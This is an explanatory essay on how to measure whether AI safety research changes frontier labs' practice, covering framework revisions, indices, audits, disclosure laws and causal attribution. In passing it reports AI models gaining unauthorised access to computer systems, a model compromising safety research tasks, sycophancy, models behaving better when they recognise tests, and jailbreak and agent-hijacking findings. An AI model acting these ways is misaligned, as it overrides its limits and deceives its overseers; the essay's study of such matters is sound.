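# How to measure whether AI safety research changes what AI labs do

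## The question and the methods that could answer it

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Most of it concerns the products of a few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. People in the field call these companies labs, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot. The word "lab" can mislead, because what these companies do with a research finding is partly a commercial decision. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a magazine article on how the field works, stresses that they are businesses with profit motives.

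The usual case for funding safety research depends on labs acting on the results. Someone finds a flaw in a model or invents a better safeguard, a lab changes how it trains, tests, deploys or governs its models in response, and the models become less dangerous. Few people have checked how often research leads to such changes. A lab may praise a paper without changing its practice, and when it does make a change, it may have had other reasons.

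*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes technical AI safety research as work on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It divides this work into assessing risks, building systems that do what their designers specified, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. For example, a study of how much a model helps a would-be attacker belongs to the first category, and filtering weapons-related text out of the training data belongs to the second.

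Outsiders who want to know what a lab does with safety research usually start with two kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. A lab publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, compares how well the model and an earlier one avoid unsafe output in long conversations that resemble real use. A safety framework is a lab's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as giving substantial help to people carrying out cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. Outside researchers have begun to grade these policies, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Labs write both kinds of document about themselves, and both have gaps. For example, OpenAI writes system cards for its big launches, so a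 smaller update can change a model's behaviour without one.

### Who produces the research

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time technical staff and another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. It puts the number of technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. These figures are educated guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader replied that DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, and another inferred from past revisions that the total might be too low by half or more.

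Labs' own teams have the best access to the models, but they cannot publish freely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read drafts for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of review affected which projects people took on.

University researchers can publish what they like but often cannot access what they want to study. Researchers writing for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test its systems. Some companies suspend researchers who report flaws.

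Among non-profits, METR and Apollo Research test frontier models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and Redwood Research works on controlling models that might misbehave. Much of their money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving also funds.

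Governments joined the field in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests on frontier models. UK AISI is among the field's largest employers, with about 50 technical staff according to the 2025 estimate.

### How a finding can reach a decision

Most researchers imagine that their work will influence a lab because someone there reads the paper. This route is also the hardest to observe. Papers circulate as preprints and on social media months before any journal publishes them, and an engineer who adjusts a training run after reading one has no reason to write down why.

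Knowledge within a lab does not guarantee that the lab will act on it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that this work had not yet "become part of the deployment process". It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but trial users liked the model, and OpenAI launched it. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. It then committed to adding sycophancy tests and treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

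So an incident led to a change that the company's own research had not. Changes have followed other incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and later described changes it had made over the following month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes a similar response at OpenAI. Public pressure is one explanation for such changes, but a company whose models break into computers also has its own reasons to act. Research may still matter, because a lab that has to respond quickly will use whatever tests or safeguards already exist.

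Tests that outsiders run under an agreement with a lab leave a far better record. In July 2025 CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents. This attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. That summer UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix its products, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that screen for forbidden content.

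Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak, a way around the company's safeguards that works for many different requests. Anthropic rebuilt the safeguard's architecture instead of patching that one vulnerability.

These are the clearest published examples of outside work changing a lab's practice, but they should be discounted somewhat. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also credits CAISI's research with the improvements, but it refers readers to the two companies' posts for the details, so it adds little independent confirmation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of access usually depends on custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope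 and publication of the results. Companies would also be much less likely to write a blog post about tests they ignored.

Research can also influence labs through shared tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a set of automated tests for tendencies such as deception. It has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed the tool to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, so that other companies will trust the results. UK AISI's toolkit for running evaluations, Inspect, has also spread widely. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its in-house system after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its evaluation platform on top of it. Neither example quite shows outside research entering a lab, because Petri began inside Anthropic, and Apollo and METR are evaluators. But tools are useful for measuring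 influence because they leave evidence of use in code and test reports, which ideas often don't.

Findings also spread when people change jobs. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from labs, and CEPA, a think tank, reports that the British institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading companies. A researcher who moves the other way, into a lab, can bring a whole research agenda without leaving a citation.

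The last route is regulation, which is slower and less direct. A finding may enter a technical standard, which may then become part of a law that requires labs to act, whether or not anyone there has read the paper. Casper and colleagues note that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, already require developers to identify and assess risks. Labs subject to these rules need methods for doing so.

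### Why the answer matters

If labs mostly ignore papers but promptly fix the flaws that contracted testers report, a funder should pay for more testers. A researcher choosing between a university, a non-profit and a lab also needs to know where their work is most likely to change what labs do. Regulators need to know which safeguards labs will adopt voluntarily, because mandating those adds least.

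Some experts already think adoption is the bottleneck, though this is their informed judgement rather than a measurement. Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They consider the science on child sexual abuse material and similar imagery comparatively mature, and think a lack of standardisation and adoption is limiting progress there.

A more alarming version of the worry appears in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The argument has four premises:

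- Labs with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and their models help with the work.
- Cautious labs progress more slowly than reckless ones, because safety tests use up computing power and failed tests mean delays.
- Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without a strong policy movement, cautious labs adopt more outside safety standards than reckless labs do.

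On these premises, every new safeguard that researchers persuade a cautious lab to adopt holds that lab back a little but doesn't affect its reckless rivals. The rivals pull ahead, and their lead compounds. The author concludes that when policy is weak, strong research could turn out worse than weak research.

The fourth premise is a claim about uptake, and the post defends it by reasoning about financial incentives, without adoption data. To test it, one could list safety practices that outsiders developed, note when each became available, and record which labs adopted it without a legal requirement, and when. If the premise is right, cautious labs should adopt more of these practices than other labs, and the gap should grow as the list gets longer. Similar adoption rates across labs would be strong evidence against it. The author allows for a milder possibility, in which research spreads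 a little everywhere and leaves even the worst lab safer than the median lab would otherwise have been.

Anyone running this test would first have to rate the labs' caution on grounds other than whether they adopt safety research. Otherwise the premise would be true by definition, and no data could test it. The evidence so far is thin. CEPA names four companies that have agreed to let the British institute test models before release: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list could be short because adoption is uneven, or because the institute began with the companies it knew best. Even if the fourth premise were confirmed, the conclusion would still depend on the premise that caution slows a lab down, which the author calls perhaps the weakest of the four.

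### Five methods, and where they come from

Citation analysis counts references to a piece of research in other documents, such as papers, government guidance, patents or system cards. It takes little work and can cover thousands of papers, but a document may cite research that had no influence on its content.

An impact case study is a short narrative, with evidence attached, written to show that specific research had a specific effect outside academia. British universities have written thousands of them for the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's periodic assessment of university research.

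Payback-style tracing uses interviews and documents to follow a project from its conception to its eventual benefits. It is based on a model that the health economists Buxton and Hanney published in 1996. It gives a fuller picture than a citation count but takes far more work.

A practitioner survey asks the people who make decisions what research they used and how. It can pick up influence that was never documented, if people remember it and are willing to report it.

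An experiment gives research to some decision-makers and not to others, ideally at random, and compares what they then do. It is the only one of the five methods that shows by design what happens without the research, and it is the hardest to arrange inside a company.

Medicine and science policy have used most of these methods for decades, largely because funders had to show what their money bought. Researchers in both fields have also published studies of how well the methods work. *Research impact* (Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues, 2016) drew on a systematic search that found more than 20 models and frameworks and 110 studies applying them. Only a handful of the models had proved robust across a range of cases, which is useful to know before building a new one for AI.

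Their review also helps explain why the effect of research is clearer in some of the cases above than in others. They argue that when everyone agrees on the problem and what a solution would look like, the effect of research tends to depend on the strength of the evidence. In other cases, the effect is indirect and hard to attribute. Everyone agrees that a flaw that lets an intruder take over a user's session is a problem, and OpenAI fixed it in a day. It was less obvious to OpenAI that an unusually agreeable chatbot was a problem before the launch, when the metrics looked good. Evidence about security flaws may therefore make labs look more responsive to research than they generally are.

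Three things about AI labs make the medical experience an imperfect guide. The first is that there are very few labs. A health researcher can survey hundreds of projects or compare many hospitals, so the oddities of any one tend to have little effect on the overall result. Suppose six labs took part in an experiment, three chosen at random received some research, and exactly those three changed their practice. If three of the six were going to change anyway, random selection would pick exactly those three one time in twenty.

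AI labs are also secretive. A clinical guideline normally lists the studies behind it, so an evaluator can check the text when someone claims that a study influenced it. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders can see little of how frontier AI systems are built, evaluated and safeguarded, and often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tallies the safety work that labs publish, so it can cover only what they chose to release.

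AI labs change what they do within months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world. Medical research takes much longer to have an effect. Greenhalgh and colleagues summarise a British study of cardiovascular research that assumed a lag of 17 years between spending on research and gains in health, and an Australian one that assumed 40. Evaluators of AI labs don't have to wait as long as medical evaluators, but a two-year study could easily end up describing models that the company has retired and decisions that no current employee remembers making.

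## What counts as a change in what a lab does

An evaluator has to establish that a lab's practice changed before asking whether research caused the change. A practice change is a difference, between two dates, in how a lab trains, tests, deploys or governs its models. A full description names the lab, the models concerned, what the lab did before and after, and roughly when it switched. Statements by a lab don't count on their own. The change doesn't have to be an improvement, because research can persuade a lab to drop a safeguard that doesn't work.

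| Type | What changes | An observable sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The data, objectives or methods that produce the model | A new model knows much less about weapons than the last one, after the lab reports filtering such text out of its data |
| Testing | Which tests the lab runs, when, and who runs them | A system card gives results for a test that earlier cards lacked |
| Deployment | Who can use the model, and behind which safeguards | Requests that used to get past a product's filters now fail |
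| Policy | Who decides about a model, and by what rules | The lab holds back a launch over a test result that it would once have accepted |

Deployment changes are the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can send the same requests to a product before and after the change. Training changes are the hardest to check, because a model's knowledge can shift for many reasons besides a new filter on its training data.

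### Commitments, reports and practice

After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let it block a launch. Keeping those promises would change its testing and its policy, but the announcement alone didn't establish either change. A commitment is a statement about what a lab will do. If a system card later gives results for the promised test, it is a report that the lab kept its commitment. The practice is the testing itself, which outsiders usually can't see, so people tend to treat the report as if it were the practice.

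Google DeepMind's survey answers show how a lab's documents can differ from its practice. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked labs how much of their safety frameworks they had implemented. DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented everything its framework required. It also disclosed "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the tested and released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the summary in the model card hadn't mentioned. The changes may well have been harmless, and DeepMind doesn't count 3.1 Pro as a new flagship model under its framework. But a reader of the model card would have assumed that the lab tested exactly what it released.

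### Hard cases

A lab that rewords its framework but carries on as before has changed a commitment but not a practice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how labs revise their frameworks, records a possible example. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve, and it now promises one at least every twelve. If its staff still hold the discussion twice a year, its practice hasn't changed. But the new wording permits conduct that the old wording ruled out, so an evaluator should note the date of the revision and look for the first decision that departs from past practice.

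A lab that stops running a test has changed its practice, even if it tells no one. But when a test disappears from the system card, the lab may have dropped the test or may only have stopped reporting it. An outsider can establish only when the lab last reported the test and when it first left it out. Labs also add things without announcing them. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, Anthropic introduced a background security measure that reduces performance on advanced tasks, without explicitly telling users.

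Labs sometimes apply a safeguard to only one product. This counts as a practice change for that product, and the record should show what the safeguard covers. Otherwise a fix to a minor product would count for as much as one that reaches every user. Internal use needs its own entry, because employees may have access to a model without the protections that customers get. One company told the Future of Life Institute survey that its formal risk rules are less strict for internal use than for release.

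An old rule that a lab applies for the first time is harder to classify. If a framework has long required stronger safeguards above some capability level, and a new model reaches that level, the lab will apply those safeguards for the first time without having changed its policy. This should count as a deployment change. Any research behind it may have shaped the rule years earlier, so an evaluator who looked only at recent papers would miss that research.

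### Revisions that labs do not announce

Safety frameworks are easy to compare over time because labs publish them in numbered versions. Zhu collected every public version from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with any explanations they had published for their revisions. Seven had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced twelve revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

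For this purpose a commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for each one's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. New commitments got entries of their own. A change was material if it altered at least one of six things:

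- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a given result.

One of DeepMind's thresholds, for example, referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.

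Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was announced if someone who read only that account would learn of it and of its direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance. If the account did neither, the change was silent. DeepMind's post reported that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so the lost number counts as partially announced. The two rates differ only in how they treat such cases:

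Strict silent rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. xAI made the other four and published no account of them. Across the eight, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is therefore 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 30% (118 of 392).

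These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. Developers tend to describe their revisions by theme, so splitting one commitment into three can make one omission count as three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer accounts were not much more informative than short ones. Accounts with more separate items were somewhat more informative, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most complete record is a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which only Anthropic publishes. It published redlines for most of its revisions but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0, where 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict count.

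Zhu also found that 75% of traced changes (230 out of 306) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. The 306 changes also exclude 173 commitments that developers added, and including those lowers the share from 75% to about 48%.

On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were thus about equally likely to omit either kind of change altogether, but more likely to describe a weakening than a strengthening in terms too general to show whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether this was intentional.

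A Claude model first coded the 710 entries using a written codebook. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three fresh runs of the same model then produced at least one disagreement on 249 entries, and Zhu re-examined all of these. That re-examination and a further blind check lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Krippendorff's alpha for the announcement question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. The strict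 rate still looks fairly solid, but the lenient rate could easily change again if other people coded the entries.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether 64% is high for corporate documents of this kind. It also measures commitments, not conduct, and the two can move in opposite directions. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the April 2025 version, it reduced this to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. Yet that summer OpenAI gave American and British government testers the access that led to the fixes described earlier.

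Anyone who uses frameworks to study the influence of research should keep copies and compare the texts rather than rely on version labels. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its label. Most of the edits were trivial, but one narrowed the range of models that Meta's framework covers.

### Scores, questionnaires and indices

Comparing versions of a framework shows what changed but not whether the framework was good to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scores the same twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched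 the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low marks can't be explained by an impossible standard alone. The gap between the best available practice and the median was widest in governance, where the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

The individual criteria are more useful than the total scores for measuring influence. If a paper recommends that labs appoint a risk officer, an evaluator can check which frameworks provided for one before the paper and which do now. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so comparisons over time are becoming possible. But the researchers scored what companies had written, and they caution that this may not match what companies do. Many commitments are also too vague to break, such as a promise that a lab "may consider" a pause.

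METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a simpler inventory of the elements in each framework. In December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. An inventory can show only that a clause exists, so an evaluator also needs to read the clause to see whether it still binds the lab.

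The institute's own index covers more than frameworks. Seven experts grade the companies on 37 indicators, and in summer 2026 the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. A change in a company's grade is poor evidence that its practices have changed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer in that time. Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each indicator.

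The questionnaire behind the grades is a better source, because it covers things that labs rarely publish and repeats most of its questions in each edition. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked what safety testing companies require before they use a model widely in-house. OpenAI cited its framework's rules for models with "Critical" capabilities and said it had no such models. Asked again in 2026, it described a system that monitors its internal coding agents, reads their full conversations, including their reasoning, and flags actions that may go against the user's intent. This suggests that deployment practice changed within about six months, although OpenAI could have begun the monitoring earlier and not mentioned it. OpenAI gave the same answer both times to a related question, saying that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad internal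 use.

These answers are still the companies' own reports, which the institute can't verify, so it has to assume they are true. Only five of the nine companies replied in 2026, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. The method therefore provides the least information about the companies that engage least with outsiders, and their practices may also be the most worrying.

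Transparency indices measure how much companies disclose, not how safely they behave. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some of the drop may reflect new indicators and the addition of less open companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it withheld both figures in 2025.

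For the 2024 edition of the index, the researchers asked companies to submit transparency reports, and those that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is good evidence that research can change what AI companies do, at least when the change is easy to make and affects a public ranking. The change didn't last everywhere, and for the 2025 edition the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

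### What stays hidden

Training is among the least visible parts of a lab's work. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose especially little about their training data and computing power, and that none adequately discloses how much the training data overlap with the tests. A lab could adopt or abandon a safety researcher's method of filtering data without any public sign. If the model then did better on a safety test, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had become safer or had been trained on the test questions.

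System cards are less useful as evidence of what a lab does than their length suggests. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they depend on internal test set-ups or on configurations that the company doesn't offer to the public. The card also includes a damaging result from UK AISI, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but this appears with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google. Anyone who codes system cards for evidence of practice should therefore read more than the summaries.

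Labs also do safety research that they never publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that draws on staff accounts and press reports, quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, disputed a similar suggestion, saying that the company does publish most of its work relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. At Google DeepMind, "strategic" papers on generative AI face a six-month embargo, according to the Financial Times. Two Anthropic researchers said that people there can publish fairly freely and that the main limit is the effort it takes.

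The post also suggests less innocent motives for secrecy. A lab might want to keep a safety technique as a selling point, or avoid criticism for not using one it considers too expensive. The author calls parts of this speculative and thinks ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work. The missing public record matters more to an evaluator than the motive. When a lab adopts a safeguard soon after a university team publishes something similar, the lab's own staff may have developed the idea first without publishing it.

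### What audits and disclosure laws could add

Auditors with access to a lab's records could settle many of these questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine training processes, records of safety decisions and internal deployment, and interview staff. An auditor could then find out whether a test dropped from a system card is still run, or whether a rule in a framework has ever affected a decision.

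Their proposal distinguishes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The next would cover the whole company and rely less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because labs keep changing their systems. To detect changes in practice, auditors would have to ask the same questions at regular intervals.

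The public would learn only what auditors could publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish results from before a model's release. METR, which has published under these terms, noted that OpenAI's review hadn't altered its conclusions. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of evaluators' findings and has the final say over their content.

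California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as METR quotes it. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can therefore be breaking the law and face fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This also gives developers a new reason to promise less. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Researchers will then have a dated record of the reasons developers give for these changes, some of which may mention research.

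Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that neither the code nor the Californian law requires enough, because a developer can explain a revision in general terms without listing what it altered. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before the Californian law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to judge the law, but there is no sign of improvement yet. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

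New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it will require large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports could help date changes in practice, since labs often change something soon after a failure. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Because they repeat each year, they could provide the before-and-after record of practice that frameworks and questionnaires lack, if the auditors check conduct as well as paperwork and can publish their findings.

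## What it means for research to have caused the change

After establishing that a lab changed its practice, an evaluator has to work out why. Suppose a university team publishes a paper showing that a lab's safeguards fail when people write in less common languages. Eight months later, the lab's new system card reports safety tests in forty languages, whereas earlier cards covered only English. The paper may have persuaded the lab to add the tests, but the lab might also have been entering new markets, answering customer complaints or copying a rival. Several of these causes could have worked together.

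### Ways of using research

Carol Weiss, who worked for years with the US government on its use of social science, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 article. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of that article, describes them roughly as follows:

| Weiss's model | How research comes to matter |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge-driven | A discovery exists, so someone develops it and puts it to use |
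| Problem-solving | People facing a decision find or commission research that tells them how to reach their goal |
| Interactive | Researchers are one of many groups that pool what they know |
| Political | People who have already taken a side use research as ammunition |
| Tactical | An organisation points to research to deflect criticism or gain prestige |
| Enlightenment | Ideas from many studies gradually change how people see a problem |
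| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow the fashions of their time |

Researchers who hope to influence a lab usually have the problem-solving model in mind. Weiss called the hope that commissioned studies would settle policy "wildly optimistic" because it requires decision-makers to face a well-defined choice that depends on information, and to have findings that are clear, arrive in time and don't threaten strong interests. A report of a security hole in a product can meet all these conditions. Research on whether a model is too dangerous to release will rarely meet them, since the lab's revenue depends on the answer.

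Weiss is also credited with a shorter list of types, which includes instrumental and conceptual use. Other scholars added symbolic use, according to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012). Invented examples show how these three would look in a lab:

- Instrumental use means that research decides a specific choice. A lab is choosing between two filters for removing weapons-related text from its training data. Its engineers read that one of them misses half of the text, so they pick the other.
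- Conceptual use means that research changes how people think. Over two years, a lab's staff read a dozen papers about models that behave better when they recognise a test. They adopt none of the methods in the papers, but they stop trusting clean results and start disguising their own tests.
- Symbolic use means that a lab cites research to defend a choice it has already made. A lab drops a slow test to save money. An employee then finds a paper that questions the test's accuracy, and the system card gives this as the reason.

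The dropped test would leave a clear citation to a paper that had no influence on the decision, while the disguised tests would leave no citation even though research had changed how the lab works. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that policymakers use research conceptually or symbolically more often than instrumentally. If labs are similar, an evaluator who looks only for papers that settled a specific choice will miss most of the influence, and one who counts every citation will include many papers that changed nothing.

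Real cases are hard to sort into these types. The National Research Council doubts that even the people who use research can say exactly how they used it. An engineer who half-remembers a paper while choosing a filter may not know whether it determined her choice or only made her more comfortable with it. Symbolic use can also have real effects later. When officials argue from evidence, their opponents find that evidence harder to ignore, and when a lab cites a paper to defend one decision, its critics have grounds to object if it ignores the same paper in another. Conceptual influence is not always good, either. Weiss warned that it may lead to "endarkenment", because the ideas that spread are often oversimplified or wrong.

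### Contribution, attribution and counterfactual effect

The language paper contributed to the new tests if it was one of their causes. Attributing the tests to the paper means giving it all or some of the credit for them. The paper's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done if the team had never published.

Shares of credit are the hardest of these to defend. If the lab needed the paper, a budget for translators and a manager who cared in order to change, no fact about the lab determines whether the paper deserves a third of the credit or half. Evaluators who need a number tend to assume one. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe an Australian study of the returns on health research that assumed research was responsible for half of all gains in health, and Australian research for about 3% of that half. The estimated return depended heavily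 on the first assumption.

Contribution is easier to define. The evaluator John Mayne argued that a programme can be a cause even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result on its own. *Making causal claims*, from MandE News, explains his idea that the programme has to be a necessary part of a package of causes that together were sufficient. In the language example, the paper, the budget and the manager form such a package. The budget and the manager wouldn't have been enough without the paper. But a different package, such as a new law and a compliance team, could have produced the same tests with no paper.

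A paper can contribute to a change that would have happened without it. Suppose two teams publish the same finding in the same week, a lab's staff read both papers, and either one would have convinced them to add tests. The lab would still have added the tests if one of the papers had not been published, so each paper has a counterfactual effect of zero. But without either paper the lab would have done nothing, so it would be strange to conclude that research had no influence. A funder deciding whether to support one more team should care about the effect of one paper given the other, while a funder deciding whether to support the whole field should care about their joint effect.

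Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, write that a contributory cause "made a difference", but they mean a difference within its package of causes. Each of the two papers would meet that standard. Readers will overestimate what the evaluator has found if they take the phrase to mean that the lab would otherwise have acted differently.

Research can also change only the date on which a lab acts. If the lab adds the language tests in January because of the paper, and would have added them in July anyway, then the effect of the paper is six months of earlier protection:

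Effect = (date the lab would have acted − date it did act) × protection per month

The paper makes no difference from July onwards, so an evaluator who credits it with every year the lab keeps running the tests will overstate its effect many times over. Six months can still matter a great deal when labs release several models a year, and even more if the lab does something irreversible in that time. If it publishes a model's weights in March, nobody can recall the copies, so a flaw that the tests catch in February could otherwise have stayed in circulation for good.

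### Whether the lab would have acted anyway

Sceptics can press the point about timing much further, particularly for safety techniques that also help a lab to sell its products. Their argument runs:

1. Some safety techniques make a product better. Customers want a model that follows their instructions and that an attacker can't hijack.
2. Labs have strong incentives to find these techniques, and the money and staff to look for them.
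3. So a lab would soon have invented or adopted such a technique without any outside research.
4. The effect of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

It follows that outside research on commercially useful techniques has little effect, even if labs use it widely. Counting adoptions would then be a poor way to measure influence, because labs would tend to adopt most readily the techniques they needed the least help with.

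The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the word "soon". Incentives don't guarantee that a lab will notice a problem in time. OpenAI had commercial reasons to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy before launch, but it didn't. It promised tests soon afterwards, as the argument predicts, but that was after the harm. Earlier research could have been valuable by prompting those tests before the incident.

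Without the paper, a lab might also have adopted a different kind of testing. If its motive was sales, it would probably have tested the languages of its largest markets. The researchers might have included languages that few customers speak but that an attacker could use through a translation tool. Both versions would appear in a system card as "multilingual testing", so an evaluator who compares only the labels would conclude that the paper changed nothing.

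Publication also matters for other labs, because any lab can use a published safeguard, while a lab that invents one can keep it to itself as a selling point. Even if the paper had no effect on the best-resourced lab, it could have led a smaller competitor to make the same change a year earlier.

The claim that someone else would have done the work applies equally to the lab's own employees. Perhaps an employee would have found the language problem if the university team hadn't, but then the team would also have found it without the employee. Considered separately, neither made much difference, but as with the two papers, that doesn't show that the lab would have added the tests if nobody had studied the problem.

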